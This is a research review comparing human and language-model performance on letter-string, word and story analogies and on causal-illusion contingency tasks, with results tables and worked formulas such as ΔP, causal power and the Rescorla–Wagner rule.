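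To test this, the researchers gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. They used one fully scrambled alphabet, beginning x y l k w b f z t n, and problems with steps of one or two letters. One group of 99 people worked on the one-step problems, and a separate group of 97 worked on the two-step problems. GPT-4 alone got 21.7% right. With code it did about as well as people, and when the researchers told it not to use code, it got 22.5% right.

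In one problem, qahv became qahm, and GPT-4 had to make the same change to kwbf. It wrote a short program to look up each letter's position. The letters of qahv were at positions 12, 13, 14 and 15, and those of qahm were at 12, 13, 14 and 17, so the last letter had moved two places. GPT-4 moved f two places and correctly answered kwbt. Nobody had told it to use code in this way or mentioned that positions mattered.

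Counting does seem to have been a large part of the difficulty. Without code, GPT-4 correctly identified the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reports ten problems that required extending a sequence by a two-letter step. GPT-4 solved only the one in which it used code to check the size of the step. In the other nine, it assumed the step was one letter and got the answer wrong.

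Lewis and Mitchell asked their models which letter came next or before in an altered alphabet, and GPT-4 was right at least 93% of the time. This is compatible with the finding above, though it seems to contradict it, because naming a letter's neighbour is easier than judging how far apart two letters are, and a solver needs to do both. The test with code shows that GPT-4 could find the right relation once it had the letters' positions, but not that it could solve these problems as people do, since people can count along a list without writing a program. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that people also commonly turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one.

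### Newer models on the same alphabet

Long, Xu and Parhi gave that scrambled-alphabet test to five recent models in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026). They tested each model configuration on 1,200 problems, half with letters one step apart and half with letters two steps apart. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting and for the other models at their default settings.

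| Model | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people scored on the two-step problems in the study by Webb and colleagues. Long and colleagues do not describe giving the models a tool for running code, so GPT-5.4 apparently kept track of the positions by reasoning in text. Even at its low reasoning setting, it got 89.33% of the one-step problems right. Altered alphabets are no longer a general obstacle for language models, though GLM-5.3's accuracy fell by half when the step increased from one letter to two.

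The comparison with people is rougher. Long and colleagues did not test people themselves, and the human figure comes from paid volunteers who spent at most ten minutes on the whole experiment. Human scores also vary between groups. For example, Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better on ordinary letter strings than the students tested in 2023.

Long and colleagues also used a single alphabet, which has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen it in training. Webb and colleagues had the same worry about GPT-4, so they tested it on a new alphabet, and its scores hardly changed. That check would be easy to repeat with the 2026 models.

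### One right answer or several

Long and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one. Earlier studies also had one correct answer per problem, and Lewis and Mitchell point out that Webb and colleagues chose theirs by intuition. Having a single correct answer is reasonable for problems like ijk, on which nearly everyone agrees. But Hofstadter was interested in taste, and in *The Copycat Project: An Experiment in Nondeterminism and Creative Analogies* (1984) he asked of analogies, "What differentiates the good ones from the bad ones?" Exact scoring doesn't capture that difference, because a clever alternative and a random string both get zero.

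Ambiguous rules may have affected the 2026 results. Suppose that bfghi becomes efghi. The intended rule is to correct the letter that breaks the alphabetical order, so hirkl should become hijkl. But "replace the first letter with e" also fits the example, and it gives eirkl. When Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten two-step problems of this kind, it missed the intended answer on all ten, even with code. Every answer it gave followed a valid alternative rule. In 2026 Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3 did worst on this kind of problem, scoring 48%, 3% and 7%. Long and colleagues did not sort the wrong answers by type, so some of them may have been defensible.

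Researchers could get closer to Hofstadter's question by asking people and models to rank several answers to each problem. They would need new puzzles, since many published works explain why wyz is a good answer and a model could repeat their explanations. They should not assume they know the human ranking either. *ARCANA* (2026), which applies Copycat's idea of slippage to visual puzzles, dismisses xy as "obviously not a preferred answer", but Mitchell lists it among the answers that people give.

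Even if people and models ranked the answers alike, they might do so through different processes. GPT-4's program for the kwbf problem included a line that would return to the start of the alphabet after the last letter. On Hofstadter's puzzle, that line would produce the popular answer xya. But programmers often write such a line just to prevent an error, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-4 represents the alphabet. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, compare language models to aeroplanes, which fly by mechanisms unlike a bird's. They may be right, but testing this requires examining how a model works internally.

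*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with two small models. The researchers copied internal signals from one letter-string problem into another to find which parts of the network handle the rule. The models solved "successor" problems more easily than "predecessor" problems. After two worked examples, a Gemma model picked the right replacement letter in only 23.6% of predecessor problems, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. Hofstadter and Mitchell say that people are also much better at recognising alphabetical order forwards than backwards, a bias they left out of Copycat. People and models may have this difficulty for the same reason, since both mostly encounter the alphabet in forward order.

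### Word analogies and the parallelogram model

In word analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", people can judge answers by how well they preserve the relation, so researchers do not need a single correct answer. The parallelogram model, which the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed in 1973, predicts which answer is best. It treats each word as a point in space, with similar words close together, and a relation as the step from one point to another. For an analogy "A is to B as C is to D", it takes the step from A to B and repeats it from C:

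D ≈ B − A + C

In a made-up two-dimensional space, man might be at (2, 1), woman at (2, 4) and king at (7, 2). The step from man to woman is (0, 3). Adding it to king gives (7, 5), and the model returns the word nearest to that point, which should be "queen". The four points form a parallelogram. Real systems use hundreds of dimensions and place words according to which other words appear near them in text. The method is less impressive than it looks, because the nearest word is often one of the three in the question, and the program returns "queen" only after excluding those.

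People often do not answer as the parallelogram model predicts. In 2020 Peterson and colleagues found that similarity to C alone predicted the full range of people's answers better than the model did. The model might be wrong, or people might recognise good analogies but struggle to produce them, and instead give a word that merely resembles C.

In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) used language models to help decide between these explanations. They gave six models the 846 problems that people had answered in Peterson and colleagues' study. They then asked 390 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the relation between C and D was to that between A and B. For "novice is to inexperience as child is to what?", people most often answered "youth", while models produced "immaturity", which the raters preferred.

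On average, raters scored five of the six models slightly higher than people, by 0.08 to 0.18 of a point, and the sixth no higher. The models scored higher mainly because they gave fewer weak answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answer to each problem, no model had a significant overall advantage, and two scored below people. Part of the models' consistency came from a setting that stopped four of them from choosing very unlikely words. People's answers weren't filtered this way, so their average included more odd ones.

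The ratings support the parallelogram model as an account of what makes a word analogy good. The better a model's answers fitted the parallelogram compared with the human answers, the larger its advantage in the ratings. Greater likeness to C slightly reduced the advantage. However, when Liu and colleagues looked at how four of the models represented the words internally, parallelograms in those representations predicted the ratings much less well than parallelograms in the separate word space. The models were good at producing answers that fit a parallelogram, but there is little evidence that they found those answers by computing one.

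## The tumour and the fortress: stories that share a causal structure

Most analogies about the world involve causes, unlike analogies between letter strings. The best-known experiments on such causal analogies use a puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weak rays would harm neither. How can a doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue?

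One good answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that only the tumour gets a strong dose. Only 2 of the 42 people Duncker tested thought of this, and both needed prompting.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story to read first. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but they are full of mines that a large force would set off, killing the soldiers and destroying nearby villages. Small groups can pass safely, but one small group cannot take the fortress. The general sends small groups down different roads so that they arrive at the same time, and together they capture the fortress.

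| Fortress story | Radiation problem |
|---|---|
| General | Doctor |
| Army | Rays |
| Fortress in the middle of the country | Tumour inside the body |
| The whole army on one road would set off the mines | Strong rays along one path would destroy healthy tissue |
| One small group is too weak to take the fortress | One weak ray is too weak to destroy the tumour |
| Small groups converge from many roads | Weak rays converge from many directions |

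The two situations share almost no objects, but they have much the same causal structure. The match is imperfect because the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would themselves do the destroying. A solver can get round this difference by describing both problems more abstractly, as cases where full force along a single path is impossible. But a description can be too abstract to help. One student read a version in which the general learns of an unmined road, and concluded only that the doctor might need new information too.

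### Being reminded and mapping

At first Gick and Holyoak let students reread the story and told them it might help. In a later experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, supposedly for a test of recall, and then tried to solve the radiation problem. Only some were told that one of the stories might contain a hint. The table combines results from three experiments and counts partial solutions.

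| What the students had | Students | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Fortress story memorised with two others, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Fortress story memorised alone, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| Fortress story to reread, with a hint | 47 | 76% |
| Fortress story memorised with two others, with a hint | 12 | 92% |

Some of these groups are small, but the gap between 20% and 92% is unlikely to be due to chance. Forgetting doesn't explain it either, since both groups recalled the story equally well. Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

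The hint told students only to look for a connection, and most could then find it. These students could map the story's parts onto the new problem but had not thought of the story on their own, which supports the earlier distinction between mapping a case and being reminded of it.

Gick and Holyoak also tried giving students the story after they had started the radiation problem, in case an unsolved problem makes people more alert to useful information. The change in order made no difference, and 35% found the solution without a hint.

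A story can also lead people to a bad solution. In another experiment, students first suggested ways for the general to take the fortress. Some proposed sending small groups one after another down the same road. Of these students, 42% later suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the others. That would not help, because the healthy tissue would receive the same total dose as the tumour. The students had been asked to write down everything they thought of, so it is unclear how many believed this idea would work.

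Even a good analogy can narrow people's thinking. Among students who had read no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% of those who had read the fortress story.

### What reminds people of an earlier case

In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) studied which kinds of similarity bring a case to mind. In their second experiment, 36 students read 32 short stories. A week later they read 20 new ones and wrote down any earlier story that each new one reminded them of.

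In one of the original stories, a hawk called Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. He shoots at her and misses. She offers him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Each student later read one of four new versions:

- **Similar in both ways.** A sportsman shoots at an eagle and misses, she gives him tail feathers, and he promises to leave eagles alone.
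- **Analogy.** A country attacks its neighbour with badly aimed missiles, the neighbour offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises peace.
- **Surface match.** An eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise not to attack, and he later shoots her with a bolt that carries them.
- **Events only.** A country sells computers in return for a promise of peace, and its neighbour later attacks with missiles that those computers guide.

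Other students rated how similar the two stories in each pair were and how "sound" the match was, meaning how well a reader could predict one story from the other.

| New story | Reminded students of the original | Soundness (1–5) | Similarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar in both ways | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Analogy | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| Surface match | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Events only | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

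The story about the eagle that died reminded students of Karla's story far more often than the one about the country that sold its computers did, although they considered the computer story a much better match. Across all 80 pairs of stories, the soundness of the match was almost completely uncorrelated with how often one story reminded students of the other (r = 0.008). Overall similarity did not predict reminding either, so the students were not simply recalling whatever they found most similar.

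Two earlier studies that Gentner and colleagues review found the same split between recalling an analogy and using it in problem-solving. In one, a story about a surgeon came to mind more often than the story about the general, but people could apply either equally well once they had it. In the other, expert mathematicians, like novices, often began by recalling problems with only a surface resemblance, but the experts rejected them more quickly, so knowledge seems to help people more in judging a match than in finding one.

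Raynal, Clément and Sander have replied that the surface advantage is partly an artefact of the materials. Some of the 1993 results are consistent with this. The stories used as surface matches had events as well as characters in common with the originals, and an event such as shooting at a bird is itself a simple relation. In the third experiment, stories that shared only characters and objects reminded people of the originals 17% of the time, compared with 52% for the usual surface matches and 7% for analogies. The rate for analogies also varied between experiments, from 44% in the first to 7% in the third. A 1987 study by Holyoak and Koh, which used versions of the radiation problem, found that surface and structural similarity affected reminding about equally.

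It is less plausible that students never took in the causal structure of the stories, because in a fourth experiment they could use it to choose between possible matches when the options were in front of them. The film study described earlier also found an advantage for surface similarity. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) still held in *Reviving inert knowledge* that surface similarities drive most remindings. That seems right as a general tendency, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the stories.

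### Which likenesses support a prediction

Once people have found a similar case, they still have to decide what they can infer from it about the new one. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed that an analogy supports a prediction only if the shared features are causally tied to the predicted one. Meperidine's chemical structure was tied to its effects in this way, but a planet's moons are not causally tied to whether it has life.

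Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010), in *Analogical and Category-Based Inference*, give an example from archaeology. At Neolithic sites in Greece, archaeologists found clay models of single female legs that had been made in pairs and later broken apart. In feudal China, a master and his vassal would mark a contract by breaking a piece of jade and keeping half each, so that they could match the halves later. The legs may have sealed agreements too. The analogy is reasonable because that purpose would explain why the legs were made in pairs and then separated.

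Hesse's condition may be slightly too strict, since mathematical and logical relations can also justify an analogy, but it explains much of how people make predictions about the physical world. Gick and Holyoak gave some students a story in which the general splits up his army in the same way, but only to put on a parade that the whole country can see. The setting and the solution were almost identical to those in the fortress story, but the reason for the solution was different. With a hint, 49% of these students found the converging rays, compared with 76% of those who read about the attack. Causal fit clearly helped, but the idea of converging from many roads helped even without it, since only 8% of students succeeded with no story.

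The original version of structure-mapping theory treats a causal link as one of several relations that connect other relations. The psychologist Lance Rips criticised this using a description of the solar system. If "the sun's greater mass and its attraction *cause* the planet to revolve" becomes "the sun has greater mass and attracts the planet, *and* the planet revolves", the statement keeps its form but gives much less reason to expect anything similar in an atom. A 1996 experiment by Lassaline supports Rips, because people drew stronger inferences from a causal relation than from a non-causal one of the same form.

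### A weaker likeness and a stronger inference

Lee and Holyoak (2008) found analogies in which making two cases less alike strengthened the inference. In their items, which Colhoun and Gentner (2009) describe, two features of a source animal each "tend to cause" another feature, and a third "tends to prevent" it.

Here is an invented item of the same kind. In the source animal, thick fur and a fast heartbeat each tend to cause a high body temperature, and large ears tend to prevent it. The animal has all three features, and its temperature is high. Animal B also has all three features. Animal C has thick fur and a fast heartbeat but small ears. Which is more likely to have a high temperature?

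B is more like the source, but C is more likely to show the effect because it lacks the feature that would cool it down. Lee and Holyoak's participants rated animals like C as less similar to the source but more likely to show the effect. If the strength of an analogical inference depended only on how well the two cases matched, they would have favoured animals like B.

A simple formula shows why C is the better bet. Let g₁ and g₂ be the probabilities that the fur and the heartbeat produce a high temperature, and let p be the probability that large ears prevent it. If the causes act independently, then

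P(high temperature) = [1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)] × (1 − p)

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the two causes succeeds. With g₁ = 0.6, g₂ = 0.5 and p = 0.5, it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Large ears halve this to 0.4 for B, but C doesn't have them, so its probability stays at 0.8.

People in such an experiment do not know these strengths and can learn little about them from a single source animal. Holyoak and colleagues therefore start by treating every strength between 0 and 1 as equally likely. They also allow for an unnamed background cause that is always present. They then give more weight to strengths that would make the source animal's high temperature more probable, and use the weighted strengths for the target.

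For C, this gives the average of q² divided by the average of q, where q is the chance that at least one of the three causes succeeds. q is squared because the same causal strengths apply to both the source and the target. The result is 0.787 / 0.875, or about 0.90. Large ears multiply this by 2/3, which gives about 0.60 for B. An animal with large ears and a fast heartbeat but thin fur would have a lower probability still, about 0.52. C and this last animal each lack one feature of the source, but the absence raises the probability for C and lowers it for the other animal.

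This result underlies the dispute over whether causal analogies need their own mental processes. Lee and Holyoak argued that theories of analogy must include causal models, and that evaluating the inference cannot be left to a separate process that runs after the mapping. In *Outsourcing the Inference Evaluation in Causal Analogies* (2009), Colhoun and Gentner report replicating the finding but dispute that conclusion. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because in Holyoak and colleagues' own theory, people also map the source onto the target first, then transfer the causal model, and only then use it to make a prediction.

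The stages are not fully independent, however. Holyoak and his colleagues argue that a preventive cause can also help people match the parts of the source to the parts of the target. If the mapping would be ambiguous without that cause, removing it can lower people's confidence in the inference, even though the cause works against the effect.

### Story analogies in language models

Tests of language models usually show the model both stories, so they test mapping but not reminding. In 2023, Webb and colleagues tested GPT-3 on story analogies as well as letter strings. Lewis and Mitchell then found that GPT models, unlike people, tended to change their choice when the answers were reordered. Paraphrasing the stories may also have affected the models more than people. A model whose answer depends on the order of the options cannot be relying only on the causal structure of the stories.

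To control for the order of the options, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, asked every question twice with the options swapped, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right story both times. Each question had a source story and two options, an analogous story that shared few words with the source and a distractor that shared many of the source's nouns. The models were versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, all small and now old.

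The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of the two stories. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers. For each word in the source story, they found the word in the other story with the most similar representation, and counted how often two words were each other's best match. In one example, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs".

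When a model answered correctly, the source had more of these mutual matches with the analogous story than with the distractor, especially in the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, the distractor had more matches in most layers. Because the distractor shared more nouns with the source, the first result suggests that the models represented some of the similarity between the roles that different things played. But the researchers did not change the matches to see whether the answers changed, so the matches may accompany a correct answer without helping to produce it.

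They also trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal signals whether it had read the source with the analogous story or with the distractor. Its accuracy averaged 82.9% across layers 20 to 30 of the Qwen model. This result is weaker because a classifier could do this partly by detecting shared nouns, without any information about the analogy. That is probably not the whole explanation, since accuracy was lower in the early layers, where shared words should be easy to detect.

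Lee and colleagues did intervene on the models in tests with word analogies, such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to what?" They used only questions for which the model knew the relevant facts and could not guess the answer without the first pair. When a model failed, they replaced the first pair with one from a question about the same relation that the model had answered correctly. This corrected up to 38.4% of the errors. For the remaining errors, they copied the model's internal representation of the second term ("Jane Austen") onto the word "as", which corrected up to 38.1% of them. These figures are probably generous, because the second is only for the combination of layers that worked best.

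The models therefore sometimes failed to extract a relation, and sometimes extracted it but failed to apply it. Lee and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings that people have most trouble extracting the relation and can apply it fairly easily afterwards. Gick and Holyoak's students likewise did well once they had a hint. In the story tasks, shared nouns misled both the models and people. But for people, surface similarity mainly affected which story came to mind. They judged the analogies sound when they saw both stories, whereas the models made mistakes even when given both.

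Larger and newer models may not have this weakness. Donvito and Lieto wrote in 2026 that no one had yet systematically assessed how well systems as recent as GPT-5.2 understand and produce analogies and metaphors. Testing whether models retrieve stories by surface features or by structure would also require a different experiment. An experimenter could put dozens of unrelated stories into a long document, add a new problem at the end, and give no hint that any story is relevant. The stories would have to be new, because the fortress and the tumour have appeared together in print since 1980 and a model could connect them from memory.

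## Pills that do nothing: seeing a cause in unrelated events

A causal analogy carries knowledge about causes from one case to another, but someone has to acquire that knowledge first. People often do this by keeping a rough mental count of cases, such as the times they or a friend took a pill and felt better. Psychologists study how well this works with the contingency task, in which a person looks through a series of cases and judges whether one thing causes another. People often conclude that a useless treatment works, an error called an illusion of causality.

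### ΔP and causal power

In a typical version, the participant plays a doctor and sees the records of 20 to 100 patients, one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a pill and whether the patient recovered. Suppose the records add up to this:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

The usual measure of the pill's effect is ΔP ("delta P"), the recovery rate with the pill minus the recovery rate without it:

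ΔP = P(recovery | pill) − P(recovery | no pill)

Here ΔP is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the pill did nothing, provided the two groups were alike in other ways. ΔP is also zero if 80 of 100 patients recover in each group, but people tend to rate the pill as more effective in that case.

The psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed another measure, called causal power. It starts from the idea that a pill can only help patients who would have stayed ill without it. For a pill that does some good,

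causal power = ΔP / (1 − P(recovery | no pill))

A pill that raises the recovery rate from 0% to 10% has a ΔP of 0.1 and a causal power of 0.1. A pill that raises it from 80% to 90% has the same ΔP, but it cures half of the 20% who would otherwise have stayed ill, so its causal power is 0.5. When ΔP is zero, causal power is also zero, unless everyone recovers without the pill, in which case it is undefined because there is nobody for the pill to cure.

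### Why coincidences persuade people

In *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013) asked teenagers to test a fictitious drug by choosing which of 40 fictitious patients got it. 75% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. On a scale from 0 (ineffective) to 100 (entirely effective), 29 teenagers with no special training rated the drug 61.7 on average. They rated another drug, which raised the recovery rate from 12.5% to 75%, only a little higher, at 70.3.

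Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review two decades of their own group's experiments. They give no effect sizes, so the review is a better guide to what strengthens the illusion than to the size of each effect. People rate a useless treatment as more effective when 75% of patients recover than when 25% do, and also when 75% of patients receive it rather than 25%. With either change, more patients receive the treatment and recover, and people give these coincidences more weight than the other three combinations of treatment and recovery. This may be why alternative medicine is popular for back pain, which often goes away by itself.

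Belief in a treatment can also sustain itself, because someone who thinks a pill works will take it often and seldom find out what happens without it. The untrained teenagers gave the useless drug to 75% of their patients. In another experiment, a useless drug caused side effects in one group's patients but not in the other's. Participants whose drug had no side effects gave it more often and believed in it more. Matute and colleagues suggest that homeopathy benefits in the same way from its reputation for being harmless.

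People make this mistake even without a personal stake. When some participants chose whom to treat and others watched the same sequence of patients, both groups gave the drug similar ratings.

A simple learning rule can make a similar mistake. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain how animals learn, keeps a number V for how strongly each cue predicts an outcome. After every case, it adjusts the V of each cue that was present:

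change in V = α × β × (λ − total V)

Here λ is 1 if the patient recovered and 0 if not, "total V" is the summed strength of all the cues present, and α and β control the speed of learning. In a simulation that Matute and colleagues describe, the cues were the pill (α = 0.3) and the general background (α = 0.1), with β = 0.8. If the first patient takes the pill and recovers, the pill's strength rises by 0.3 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.24 and the background's by only 0.08. Untreated patients who recover then strengthen only the background. As the background comes to predict recovery by itself, the pill's strength falls back towards zero. This takes longest when both the pill and recovery are common, which is also when people are most easily misled.

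The rule contains no beliefs about medicine, so two learners can make the same pattern of errors without sharing any beliefs. But the rule eventually gets close to the right answer, whereas people can still show the illusion after 100 patients. García‐Arch, Rodríguez‐Ferreiro and Barberia (2024) found in *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* that, with repeated exposure, some people's illusions shrank while others' stayed the same.

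### What reduces the illusion

Barberia and colleagues gave another 31 teenagers a lesson of about 80 minutes before the task. The experimenters first falsely claimed that a piece of ordinary ferrite, worn on the wrist, improved mind and body, and had the pupils try it in exercises with no proper comparison. Then they explained why a fair test needs to show what happens without the treatment, and admitted that the ferrite did nothing.

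The trained pupils rated the useless drug at 30.6 on average, about 1.2 standard deviations below the untrained group. They rated the effective drug at 71.8, so the lesson had not simply made them suspicious of both drugs. They also gave the useless drug to only 56% of patients. This accounted for only part of the improvement, so they probably interpreted the evidence better as well.

Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, tried a similar lesson with 1,668 pupils in 40 Spanish schools, using a metal ring instead of the ferrite. Before they learned the truth, 90% of the pupils who tried the ring said it worked at least a little. The reported effect size was 0.48 just after the lesson and 0.27 six months later, when a smaller group did a new task about mutant aliens. The paper labels these figures d, but its test statistics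 match the rank-biserial correlation, a measure for which the same number means a larger effect. By that measure, a randomly chosen untrained pupil gave a higher rating than a trained one about 74% of the time just after the lesson and 63% six months later. A figure of 50% would mean no effect.

Shorter instructions can work too. Matute and colleagues report that people do better when an experimenter tells them to give the treatment in about half of the cases, or mentions another possible cause of the outcome. But the advice to act less often is wrong for superstitions about bad luck. Someone who avoids row 13 on aeroplanes needs to sit there more often to find out that nothing happens. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* found that the illusion was no weaker when people knew that chance had decided who got the drug.

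### Is zero always the right answer?

Some of the measured illusion comes from the rating scale. Most studies use one that runs from "no effect" to "completely effective", so people cannot rate a treatment as harmful. Ng, Lee and Lovibond argue in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (2024) that this can inflate the average rating, because there are no negative ratings to offset the positive ones and people may avoid the bottom end of a scale. Their experiments supported this, though they concluded that the illusion is real.

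People may also tend to report a causal relation even when they can tell there is none. In *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2024), 371 students clicked on a circle, then gained points, lost points or neither, and said whether their click had caused the result. They were right about 80% of the time but tended to say their click was the cause, especially when they gained points. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which frequent outcomes made people more willing to report a cause but no worse at telling real causes from false ones. This tendency can be sensible, because missing a real cause, such as a predator rustling the leaves, may do more harm than a false alarm.

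Prior beliefs matter as well. The psychologist Jessica Lee and colleagues point out that the standard task assumes people begin with none. Imagine a reasoner who thinks that a pill might help or do nothing but cannot do harm. Beforehand, this reasoner considers every causal power from 0 to 1 equally likely, and likewise every rate of natural recovery, and then weights them by the patients' records, as in Holyoak and colleagues' theory of causal analogies. The results for three useless pills are:

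| Patients | Recovery rate in both groups | Average estimate of causal power |
|---|---|---|
| 32 treated, 8 untreated | 25% | 0.12 |
| 32 treated, 8 untreated | 75% | 0.31 |
| 100 treated, 100 untreated | 40% | 0.08 |

This reasoner allows no value below zero, so any remaining uncertainty pulls the average above zero. Uncertainty is greater when many patients recover, because only patients who stay ill can show that the pill failed. A careful person could therefore answer 30 out of 100 after seeing 40 patients, and higher when recovery is common.

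The untrained teenagers averaged about twice that, so uncertainty explains at most part of their error. Uncertainty also wouldn't excuse the error in someone who thought the pill was as likely to harm as to help, because that person's best estimate would be close to zero on a scale that included both harm and benefit.

### Suspicious patients and striking eyes

People can also see false causes without a coincidence. In the 1960s some clinical psychologists asked patients to draw a person and looked for signs of their troubles in the drawing. Many believed that suspicious patients drew unusual eyes, although research had not confirmed it. Loren and Jean Chapman (1967) gave students a set of drawings, each labelled with the supposed problems of the patient who drew it. They had paired the drawings and problems so that suspicious patients were no more likely than others to draw unusual eyes.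 The students still reported seeing the link, and they named much the same signs as the clinicians. This is an illusory correlation, a belief that two things go together when they do not.

The students linked eyes with suspicion more because the two are related in meaning (suspicious people watch others) than because they miscounted. The illusion persisted even when the Chapmans arranged the drawings so that the true correlation was negative.

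People have long expected causes to resemble their effects. John Stuart Mill listed this as a common fallacy in *A System of Logic* (1843), citing the old belief that a fox's lungs could treat asthma because foxes breathe so well. Homeopathy's founding principle, that like cures like, is similar. Resemblance can be a good guide when it suggests that two things work in the same way. Meperidine gave mice the same S-shaped tail as morphine, which suggested that the two drugs acted similarly on the body and led to the correct guess that meperidine would also relieve pain. There is no comparable reason to think that eating a fox's lungs would help someone breathe.

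Language models make a related mistake with drug names. *What's in a Name?* (2026) found that they often judge made-up drugs effective if the names contain familiar parts, though less often when they reason step by step.

### Three language models as doctors

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, adapted the contingency task for language models. They wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients in which the treatment made no difference, and asked three models to rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The lists used invented names (such as the medicine "Glimber"), labels (such as "treatment A"), alternative therapies or real drugs. Each model answered every question ten times, and only a rating of zero counted as correct.

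| Model | Mean rating | Median rating | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | 75 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 50 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 50 | 20.5% |

The models did err. GPT-4o-mini's average is far higher than reasonable uncertainty could justify, but it is less clear how badly the other two models did.

The models had to reply with only a number. To find ΔP, they would have had to sort and count dozens of records without writing out any steps, and models of that period counted poorly. Carro and colleagues expected exact calculation to be easy for the models, but a person who had to answer immediately after glancing at the same list would also struggle.

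The scale was one-sided, which inflates people's ratings. The instructions also defined the midpoint, 50, as "quite effective", whereas a model might use it to indicate uncertainty. This could explain why the median was exactly 50 for both Claude and Gemini. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme ratings and suggest trying a yes-or-no format.

Zero was not always the best answer either. One question was about paracetamol and fever, and a doctor who knows that paracetamol lowers fevers shouldn't abandon that belief after seeing a few dozen records. A higher answer might therefore reflect medical knowledge, though zero is defensible because the question included the words "based on this information". Prior knowledge cannot explain the whole result, since ratings were no lower for invented treatments.

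Carro and colleagues print only one list in full, covering 32 patients. They summarise it as an 80% recovery rate in both groups, but in the records only half of each group recovered (13 of 26 treated patients and 3 of 6 untreated patients). ΔP is still zero, but with only six untreated patients, the reasoner described above would put the pill's causal power at about 0.22. The list also begins with 13 treated patients in a row who recovered, which might sway a reader who gives early cases extra weight. They did not test the effect of order.

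They also tested no people, and they warn against comparing their figures directly with earlier human results. The teenagers' average of 61.7 falls between the models' averages, but the teenagers chose whom to treat and saw one patient at a time. A better test of whether models share the human error would vary how common recovery and treatment are, and check whether the models' ratings rise and fall as people's do. There seems to be no such test, and no retest of this task on newer models.

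An earlier version of the study, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), also included questions about superstitions. In one, the models read that breaking a mirror is said to bring seven years of bad luck, followed by two people's accounts in support. In one account the bad luck started before the mirror broke, and in the other it had a more ordinary cause. When asked to rate how likely bad luck was, given a broken mirror, GPT-4o-mini averaged 57, Claude 27 and Gemini 14. These ratings are hard to interpret, because someone who thinks misfortune is common could give a high rating without believing that broken mirrors cause it.

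### Illusory correlation in newer models

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with about 100 people on each of three tasks. One task adapts an idea from Hamilton and Gifford's 1976 experiment, in which people overestimated how often members of a smaller group behaved badly. Participants read about two communities of animals and chose which one to take a teammate from. The larger community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, the same proportion. In a similar task, participants chose between shares in two companies. In the third, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely two events were to be connected.

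| | Chose the smaller community | Chose the smaller company | Rating of the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

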